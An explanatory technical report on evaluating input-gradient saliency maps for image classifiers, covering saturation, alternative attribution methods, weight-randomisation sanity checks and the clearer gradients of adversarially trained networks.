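# Evaluating input-gradient explanations of image classifiers

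## Input gradients and what is asked of them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "gazelle", "fireboat" or "tiger cat". Its accuracy is easy to measure with a set of labelled pictures. It is much harder to find out why it gave a particular picture a particular label, because the computation runs through millions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. The input gradient is one of the oldest tools for this, and one of the quickest to compute. It is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the classifier's output would change if that value increased very slightly. Researchers use it both as an explanation and as a component of more elaborate explanations, and they have disagreed for over a decade about how useful it is.

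### Logits, gradients and saliency maps

A picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all; call the whole list x. From x the network computes one raw score for every class. This score is the logit, S_c(x) for class c, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

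P_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

The sum runs over all the classes. With only two classes and logits of 3 and 1, the probabilities come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. The class with the highest logit always has the highest probability, and that class is the prediction. (Only the differences between logits matter here: raise all of them by the same amount and the probabilities stay as they were.)

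The input gradient of class c is the vector of partial derivatives ∂S_c/∂x_i, with one entry for every number in x. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.5, then raising that value by 0.01 with the other inputs fixed raises the logit by about 0.005. The gradient is computed by backpropagation, as in training, but with derivatives taken with respect to the pixel values instead of the weights. A single backward pass gives all 150,528 entries, so the method takes little compute.

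The gradient contains too many signed numbers for a person to read, so researchers turn it into a saliency map, an image with one importance value per pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the classic method, which is to take the absolute value of every entry and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A pixel whose red, green and blue entries are −0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 gets the value 0.8.

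Dropping the signs loses information, because a positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the logit and a negative one means that brightening it lowers the logit. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left absolute-value maps out of their comparison of methods because such maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that whether the signs help a viewer depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient is a signal for the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that this is because a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients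 and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are balls. The colour scale also affects how a map looks. A few pixels have gradients far above the rest, and unless these are capped (at the 99th percentile, say), the map may come out almost entirely black. Two people can therefore publish quite different pictures of the same gradient, which matters when a method is judged by its pictures.

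### From explanation vectors to localised objects

The idea is older than deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues took the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input and called it the explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls when that feature increases, and its size shows how strongly.

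Their image experiment used scanned digits of 16 by 16 pixels and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on 100 examples to tell twos from eights. Because a support vector machine outputs a decision but no probability, they fitted a smoother stand-in classifier that agreed with it on 98% of the test digits, and took the stand-in's gradient. For many of the twos, the explanation vector contained the strokes that an eight has and a two lacks. They then made a series of artificial digits by stepping along the vector. Some of the twos turned into eights, but several eights never became twos. The vectors were also fainter on test digits than on training digits.

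The gradient of that stand-in is, by its formula, a weighted sum of differences between the digit being explained and the training digits, so it is unsurprising that it looks like parts of digits. A deep network's gradient is not guaranteed to look this way, and this difference matters for the rest of the report.

Baehrens and colleagues also tested gradients on molecules, in what may count as an early evaluation against outside knowledge. They trained a classifier on counts of 142 chemical substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations, then ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of ten groups that chemists knew to cause mutations ranked near the top (mean rank 19), and five groups known to counteract them ranked near the bottom (mean rank 138 of 142). This agreement is reassuring because both the model and the explanation had to be right to produce it, whereas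 disagreement would have been much harder to interpret. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) identifies this as the basic difficulty in testing explanations, since a map that looks wrong may be the fault of the explanation method or of a classifier that the method describes correctly.

Simonyan and colleagues extended the gradient method to deep networks, using a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the gradient of the logit, where Baehrens and colleagues had used the probability. They based this choice on another experiment, in which they searched for an artificial image with the highest possible score for a class. Such a search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores, so the image need not show anything characteristic of the class. They tried maximizing the probability and got poor images.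 Using the logit also avoids a gradient that shrinks as the probability approaches 1. With two classes, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit difference times P(1 − P), so at a probability of 0.999 it is about a thousandth of the logit-difference gradient. The logit has remained the usual choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, still takes it as the quantity to explain.

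For a linear classifier with S_c(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w, so it is easy to justify reading the gradient as importance, since a pixel with a large weight counts for more. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function (its first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues also described the pixels with the largest gradients as those that need to change least to move the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is not mathematically guaranteed, and they tested this expectation.

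The test was the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a system must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The method took the top 5% of pixels in a class's saliency map as samples of the object and the lowest 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program then used the colours of these samples to divide the photograph into object and background, and the answer was a box around the largest connected object region. Repeating this for the five most probable classes gave an error rate of 46.4% over the five guesses. The winner of the challenge reached 29.9%, but its system was trained on boxes drawn by people, whereas this network was trained only on class names. The same group's entry the year before, which was also trained on boxes, had an error rate of 50.0% on the same dataset.

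So the gradient of a network with no training in localisation does carry information about where the object is. How much is less clear, since the segmentation program filled in most of each object from colour alone. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, later applied the gradient procedure to a newer network, VGG-16, and found an error of 61.1% with a single guess, against 56.5% for their own method. The network, the images and the number of guesses all differ, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 46.4%. Another problem is that a good explanation may include pixels outside the object's box. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may well be part of the reason for the label. A test with boxes would count the leaf pixels as a mistake even if the classifier did rely on them.

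### A slope is not a contribution

People who look at a saliency map tend to read a bright pixel as one that the prediction could not have done without. The gradient does not support that reading, even in the simplest cases. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar should go into the second. If the person holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the forecast is $115,000, with $105,000 coming from the first and $10,000 from the second. The second investment therefore ranks higher by the effect of a small change but lower by its contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

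In this example the gradient at least points to something. It can also vanish altogether, as in a one-variable function that Sundararajan and colleagues use:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The expression max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which many image classifiers apply between their layers. The function f equals 0 at x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and a saliency map with x as its only pixel would be black. Yet setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so the whole output depended on x. This is called gradient saturation. There is so much evidence that slightly more or less of it does not change the output. Baehrens and colleagues encountered the problem in 2009 at the centre of a cluster of data points, where the class probability peaks. They proposed using second derivatives there, but conceded that these do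 not help where the function is flat over a whole region.

Deleting pixels one at a time can also miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows why with a small network that has two inputs and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are 0. Deleting either input, by setting it to 0, leaves the output at 1 because the other input suffices, but deleting both lowers the output to 0.

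Suppose we now want one number for each input's contribution. Deleting either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so each number should be 0. Deleting both lowers the output by 1, so the numbers should add up to 1. No pair of numbers meets both requirements, so an explanation with one number per pixel cannot always capture every effect of deletion. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for five well-known methods: their values match the effect of deletion for groups of every size only when the model behaves linearly.

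Sundararajan and colleagues consider saturation a defect of gradients. They require that if an input and a neutral baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero value. The gradient breaks this rule at x = 2. Shrikumar and colleagues also count it as a limitation that a gradient describes behaviour at only one point. But the rule presupposes a baseline, which a gradient doesn't have. Ancona and colleagues instead distinguish two tasks that coincide only for linear models, which seems the better view. The first is to find how to alter an image to change the output. This requires the slope, which designers of adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that flip the prediction, use for this purpose. The second is to find how the presence of a feature affected the score, which requires a baseline and a larger step. The mistake at x = 2 is to use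 the slope for the second task. Sarpong and Commey extend the point to the whole field when they write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

### Five methods for comparison

Most alternatives to the plain gradient are attempts to repair saturation, visual noise or both, and five of them recur in the tests.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input goes to zero, which makes black the implicit baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that every pixel of a black ball on a white background therefore gets the value 0. In the saturated example, the input is 2 and the gradient is 0, so the product is still 0.

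Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline image (often black) to the actual image, then multiplies this average by the difference between the two images. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This equals the change in f, because the values always add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline.

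SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradients. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that much of the speckle in a raw map comes from gradients that fluctuate between nearly identical images. They saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation discards the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also discards the signal at a ReLU if the signal itself is negative.

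Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose activation maps still retain spatial information. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, then sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16.

### Four separate demands

Selvaraju and colleagues required a map to single out the class in question and to have high resolution, and they tested its faithfulness to the model separately. Smilkov and colleagues wanted the map for "monkey" to fall on the monkey in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, and they wanted the highlights to stay on the object and off the background. The example of the butterfly's leaf shows why it is risky to require that highlights stay off the background. Other papers give further lists, but four properties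 cover most of what people want from these maps, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat asleep on a checked blanket at the left and a dog at the right. Unknown to the user, most cats in the training photographs lay on such blankets, so the classifier's "cat" logit depends on the checks and hardly at all on the cat, while its "dog" logit depends on the dog's ears.

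Input gradients are perceptually aligned if moving an image along the gradient of a class adds features that people associate with that class. A map from any source can be tested the same way, by adding it to the photograph and looking at the result. A sketch of whiskers and pointed ears would pass, since it makes any picture more cat-like. But it would not be a faithful explanation of this classifier, because whiskers barely change the "cat" logit.

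Class sensitivity means that explanations of different classes on the same image differ in the way the classifier's evidence for those classes differs. Two patterns of random dots differ from each other but do not meet this requirement. A soft round blob over the blanket for "cat" and another over the dog's head for "dog" do track the evidence. But a blob cannot show whether the classifier relied on the blanket's checks, weave or colour, so the map lacks fine-grained quality, which is meaningful detail at the scale of pixels.

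The reverse case is an explanation that simply traces every edge in the photograph, down to the whiskers and the lines on the blanket. It is very detailed, but it is the same for "cat", "dog" and "fireboat". Smilkov and colleagues warn of a similar problem in practice, where multiplying a gradient by the pixel values can add the photograph's edges to a map that had none of its own.

An explanation is faithful when what it marks as important agrees with what the classifier's output depends on. A faithful map could be a scatter of dots on the blanket, marking exactly the pixels whose small changes move the "cat" logit, with the strength of each dot matching the size of that pixel's effect. Such a map fails on perceptual alignment, because a person sees only grain and adding it to the photograph brings out nothing that resembles a cat.

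Unlike the other three properties, faithfulness must be defined relative to a particular change in the input. The gradient is faithful to infinitely small changes by definition, so a test can find it unfaithful only by using larger changes, such as deleting a patch. The flat function above shows how much the effects of small and larger changes can differ.

Perceptual alignment and faithfulness are the two properties people most easily confuse, because a map that looks sensible seems true. Ancona and colleagues warn that viewers prefer explanations close to their own expectations over ones that may reflect the network better. Almost any group of viewers would prefer the sketch of whiskers to the scatter of dots. Smilkov and colleagues note that one cannot tell in advance whether the speckle in a gradient map is a flaw of the method or an accurate record of how the network decides.

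Published verdicts on the plain gradient differ even on class sensitivity, which looks like the easiest demand to check. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) listed the gradient among methods that are detailed but not class-specific, arguing that the maps for different classes are nearly identical. However, the cat and dog maps they print as evidence come from guided backpropagation. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026) compare methods in a table where the gradient passes on class sensitivity, fails on perceptual alignment and gets half marks for faithfulness to the local computation. It loses marks on faithfulness, despite being an exact derivative, because they want an explanation to capture the linear operation that the network in effect applies to the given image. That operation differs from the derivative in networks with attention layers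 or smooth activation functions. The marks are also their own judgement, and their own method passes in every column. Neither the printed maps nor the pass for class sensitivity is a measurement of the plain logit gradient.

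## Randomising the network's weights

An explanation that describes a classifier should change when the classifier does. Saliency maps can therefore be tested without knowing what a correct map looks like, by erasing what a network has learned, recomputing the map for the same image and checking whether it changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Plain gradients passed and guided backpropagation failed, although the two methods differ only in how they handle ReLUs on the backward pass.

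The tests arose from a concern that saliency maps might show the edges in an image rather than what the classifier used. An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It has no access to a classifier and so cannot explain one, but its output looks much like several kinds of saliency map. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the classifier used the bird, even though an edge detector would have produced much the same picture.

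### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

The first test replaces trained weights with random numbers. In the version that Adebayo and colleagues call cascading randomisation, they randomised the top layer, which produces the logits, then each layer below it in turn until no trained weights remained, and computed a new map after every step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

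In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". They trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of these images. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

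Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed values and the other on the absolute values. They compare the order of the pixels from least to most important, and equal 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, here 5 pixels wide. The fourth summarises the edge directions in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) and correlates the histograms of the two maps. As a baseline for no similarity, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

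### What changed and what did not

| Method | Weights randomised from the top down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Changes somewhat, but most of the digit still lights up |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

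On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation between the original gradient map and the map from the randomised network fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The guided backpropagation map stayed the same throughout, as did the guided Grad-CAM map, which is a guided backpropagation map multiplied by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

The 2018 result for guided backpropagation needs correcting. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the experiment in *When Explanations Lie* and got different maps. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer. Guided backpropagation is therefore insensitive to the upper part of the network. This failing is narrower than the one reported in 2018, but it is still serious because the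 last layer determines the prediction.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients keep the object visible because they multiply by pixel values, a step Smilkov and colleagues warned about. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors in place of gradients and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero. An analyst could easily mistake such a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

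Plain gradients are not immune to edges either. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a tiny untrained network that slides one 3 by 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

where l on the left is the network's output, k and l on the right run from −1 to 1, and a equals 1 wherever the ReLU lets the filter's response through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, all the neighbouring positions are on or all are off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of on and off changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows edges although the network has learned nothing, which means that a visible outline in a gradient map is weak evidence of anything the classifier has learned.

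### How guided backpropagation recovers the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the sharpness of guided maps with some algebra on a small random network. The network cuts the image into patches and applies many random filters to each patch. It then applies a ReLU and computes every logit as a weighted sum of the results, again with random weights. For one patch y, the backward pass produces

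Σ_i h(V_i) w_i, summed over the filters with w_i · y > 0

Here w_i is a filter and V_i is the weight that connects its output to the logit. For the plain gradient, h(V) is V. For guided backpropagation, h(V) is V when V is positive and 0 otherwise.

A patch of two pixels illustrates the difference between the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Let the patch y be (1, 0), and let two filters respond to it, (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8). A filter responds only if its product with y is positive, so its first entry must be positive, but its second can be anything. If both filters have weight 1, their sum is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. If the weights are 1 and −1, the sum is (0, 1.6), which is perpendicular to the patch. Random weights are negative half the time, so in the plain gradient the parts along the patch tend to cancel, and Nie and colleagues prove that the map approaches random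 noise as the number of filters grows. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so over many filters the parts along the patch add up while the perpendicular parts cancel, and the map approaches the input image whichever logit it is meant to explain.

The number of filters needed depends mostly on their size. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, at most about a thousand are needed for an error below 0.1. In an experiment with 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a tabby cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. When Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to the whole image instead of a small patch, guided backpropagation also produced noise. Even 70,000 such units, applied to a reduced image, did worse than 64 local filters.

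This theory also explains the edges in the one-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues. That network sums its ReLU outputs with equal positive weights, so guided backpropagation has no negative signal to discard and equals the plain gradient. The two methods differ in a network with both positive and negative weights.

The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, and higher layers remove further patches of the image, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph, typically the object without its background. To explain why the map hardly depends on the logit, Nie and colleagues claim that the backward signals from any two units in the first dense layer (a layer whose units each connect to every unit in the layer below) produce almost the same image. Their evidence is that the weights of two such units in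 VGG-16 have similar histograms. This is weak evidence because two units can have the same histogram and quite different arrangements of weights.

The experiments with partly trained copies of VGG-16 are more convincing. With trained weights up to the first layer of the last convolutional stage and random weights above it, the guided map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. Randomising only the first layer blurred the map, and randomising only a middle layer left much of the background in it. The guided map therefore depends on the learned weights of the convolutional layers, especially the early ones, and hardly at all on the dense layers, which compare the evidence for different classes. For the same reason, the map is nearly identical when the class changes.

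Nie and colleagues prove no theorem about plain gradients in trained networks. They think training probably biases the gradient towards pixels relevant to the class, which is reasonable but does not follow from their algebra.

### Backward rules that converge

Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the derivative with another rule on the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these and found that only DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, depended properly on the later layers. They proved why several of the others did not.

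The rule they analyse most closely passes a positive quantity called relevance backward from the logit. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing. Each layer's rule can therefore be written as a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of these matrices.

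Products of this kind lose information quickly. Suppose every layer applies the same matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the backward pass starts with the vector (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one layer the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are still clearly different. After four layers they are (41, 40) and (40, 41), and the two maps look the same once they are rescaled to a common range of brightness. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which can be written cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any vector v gives (γᵀv)c. The upper layers determine v, so they can change only the number γᵀv, which sets the overall brightness, and not the pattern c.

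The gradient is also a product of matrices, one for each layer:

∂S_c/∂x = W₁ᵀM₁ W₂ᵀM₂ ⋯ Wₙᵀ v_c

The W are the weights, each M has a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and v_c selects the class. But weights can be negative, so contributions can cancel and the theorem does not apply. To test convergence in practice, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random vectors down from the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, and measured each pair's cosine similarity at every layer, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 with nearly all the modified rules. The vectors did not converge with DeepLIFT or with a rule that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions mix, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, the vectors converged there too.

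The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which applies an extra ReLU that makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues for this case. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single account of both kinds of method, based on how closely the backward signal aligns with the input. The account doesn't require non-negative matrices, and it implies that randomising weights will change a map if doing so destroys the alignment.

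An insensitive map can still be of some use. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where small local features may predict the diagnosis and the upper layers have little conflicting evidence to combine. The upper layers matter much more in a photograph with a cat and a dog.

### Signs, tasks and the order of randomisation

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), was less favourable to plain gradients. It claimed that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that such results depend on how one processes the maps before comparing them, particularly on whether one takes absolute values. Randomisation can scramble the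 signs of a map's values but leave their magnitudes roughly unchanged. The rank correlation of the absolute values then stays high, while that of the signed values drops to zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both versions, and for Integrated Gradients they disagree in this way. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, because with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel the value 0 whatever the weights are. Two maps of an MNIST digit must therefore match over most of their area. Rescaling every map to run from −1 to 1 also removes differences in the sum of the values, which reflects the size of the logit and which Sundararajan and Taly printed under each of their maps. Adebayo and colleagues accept this but reply that the sum would not affect how people see the picture. Both sides seem right, since the signed values depend on the learned weights, but a viewer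 can't tell this from an absolute-value picture.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a different objection, which concerns the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may well respond to the digit, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight it too, so the two maps would agree even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same effect. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose averaging the difference between the trained and the random map over several tasks to which the same image could belong.

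One study tested guided backpropagation and the plain gradient on tasks where the correct map should differ from anything a random network produces. In one task, some MNIST digits had a rectangle or an empty circle added. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, were placed side by side, and only the first counted towards the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Both methods passed on these tasks. With the paired pictures, for example, both highlighted the picture that mattered, while the maps of untrained networks highlighted both pictures.

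This evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and it is consistent with the partial-recovery theory. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with a fully random one, and the guided map can change between them because their convolutional layers differ. Their result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower finding that the guided map barely depends on the top layers. The narrower finding matters most to someone debugging a classifier.

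*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2022) criticises the order of randomisation and the choice of similarity measure. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for many steps. Those layers still respond to the bird's outline and pass strong signals upward, so a correct explanation of the partly randomised network might still mark the bird. Nobody knows how much the map should change at each step, so a higher similarity is not always a worse result.

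The 2018 results show the effect of the measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, close to those of guided backpropagation, so by this measure its maps changed little. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless counted Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing. Fine-grained noise gets a perfect result from every measure, because two unrelated noise patterns have a similarity of about zero. The comparison therefore favours grainy maps over smooth ones, and the plain gradient gives some of the grainiest.

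Some of these problems have remedies. Sixt and colleagues noticed that randomising the last layer sometimes reverses the sign of an entire map, so they also compared each map with its negative and kept the higher similarity. Their experiment with random vectors goes further by leaving the weights alone and randomising only the signal that travels back from the top. The network's response to the image does not change, so any remaining similarity must come from the backward rule. Yona and Greenfeld's designed tasks address the problems that come from the photographs, and they also let the tester know roughly what the correct map is.

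### What passing the test establishes

A plain gradient can hardly fail this test, because its formula is a product of the network's weights and so it changes when they do. The test is more informative about methods that alter this formula or average gradients, and the results may vary between applications. Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when they shuffled the labels. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, ran a randomisation check on a crop-disease classifier and concluded that its SmoothGrad maps depended largely on the structure of the image. The task may explain the difference, since the crop photographs show a single leaf in a consistent position on a plain background, much like the digits that Yona and Greenfeld warned about.

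A method can fail this test and still do well on others. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, applied guided backpropagation at an early layer of VGG-16 and measured how often the strongest point of the map fell on the object. Guided backpropagation scored 0.88, against 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and 0.46 for random maps. A method that recovers the object from the photograph should do well on this measure, even if it reveals little about how the network chose the class.

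A saliency method can pass the randomisation test without explaining anything. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and output the resulting noise as a saliency map. Its maps would change completely whenever any weight changed, so it would pass every version of the test. The plain gradient is much better than this program, but showing that requires other evidence. Randomisation shows that the gradient depends on what the network has learned, but not whether the pixels it marks are the ones the prediction relied on.

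## Perceptual alignment in standard and robust classifiers

The plain gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like coloured speckle, even when the classifier is accurate and the photograph shows one large object. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the speckle depends on how the network is trained. They compared standard networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes. The standard networks' gradients had no coherent pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object. Tsipras and colleagues only clipped and rescaled the gradients for display, so the difference came from the networks, not from image processing.

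They plotted the gradient of the training loss, −log P_y(x) for the correct class y, which depends on every logit, not only that of y. Later experiments that use the gradient of a single logit show the same contrast between standard and robust networks.

### Training against the worst case

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst version of each image within a fixed distance:

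min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here L is the loss, δ is a change to the image, and ε is the budget, the largest change allowed. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the most damaging change, and the outer minimum represents training that adjusts the weights in response. In practice, a program alternates between the two. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and changes the image in a step that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the budget, the program moves back to the nearest change within it. After several such steps, it updates the weights so that the altered image gets the original label. The attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although its steps raise the loss.

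Researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, Tsipras and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 for the simplified ImageNet, which is about one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. People do not notice changes this small, so a network that is also insensitive to them should depend more on features that people can see.

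Tsipras and colleagues support this idea with a simple mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases, and d weak features each equal ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.04, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time. The most accurate simple classifier uses this average, and its gradient is spread evenly over the weak features.

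An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves the average from 0.04 to −0.04, and accuracy falls below 1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 cannot change its sign. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Its gradient points to one feature, so a person could read it easily. The standard classifier's gradient has no visible pattern, but it describes that classifier just as accurately.

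Robust gradients also look clean because training with an ℓ∞ budget favours gradients with a few large entries and many zeros. When the budget ε is small, the attacker's best change raises the loss by about ε times the size of the loss gradient g. This size is the sum of the absolute entries of g for an ℓ∞ budget, where the attacker shifts every pixel value by ε, and the ordinary length of g for an ℓ2 budget. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) have almost the same length, but their absolute entries add up to 1 and 1.4, so training with an ℓ∞ budget favours the first.

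Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. In deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that larger ℓ∞ budgets gave sparser gradients. Training with ℓ2 budgets did not increase sparsity on a measure that ignores the gradient's overall size. The dark, empty background in many published maps of robust networks is thus partly a result of the researchers' choice of norm. Sparsity is distinct from perceptual alignment, since networks trained with ℓ2 budgets also pass the visual test for alignment.

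### Following the gradient to another class

In the visual test, a researcher takes a photograph and chooses a target class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. A program computes the gradient of the target's score with respect to the pixels, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Whenever the total change exceeds the budget, the program moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, as in adversarial training. The researcher then looks at the final image for features of the target class. (Tsipras and colleagues used a version without a target, in which the image moves away from its own class towards any other.)

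The budget has to be much larger than in training for the changes to be visible. Tsipras and colleagues trained on the simplified ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and tested with 40. A budget of 40 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes every value by about 0.1. With standard networks, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph. The result for robust networks often looked like a picture of another class, and blending it with the original gave a fairly natural series of intermediate images.

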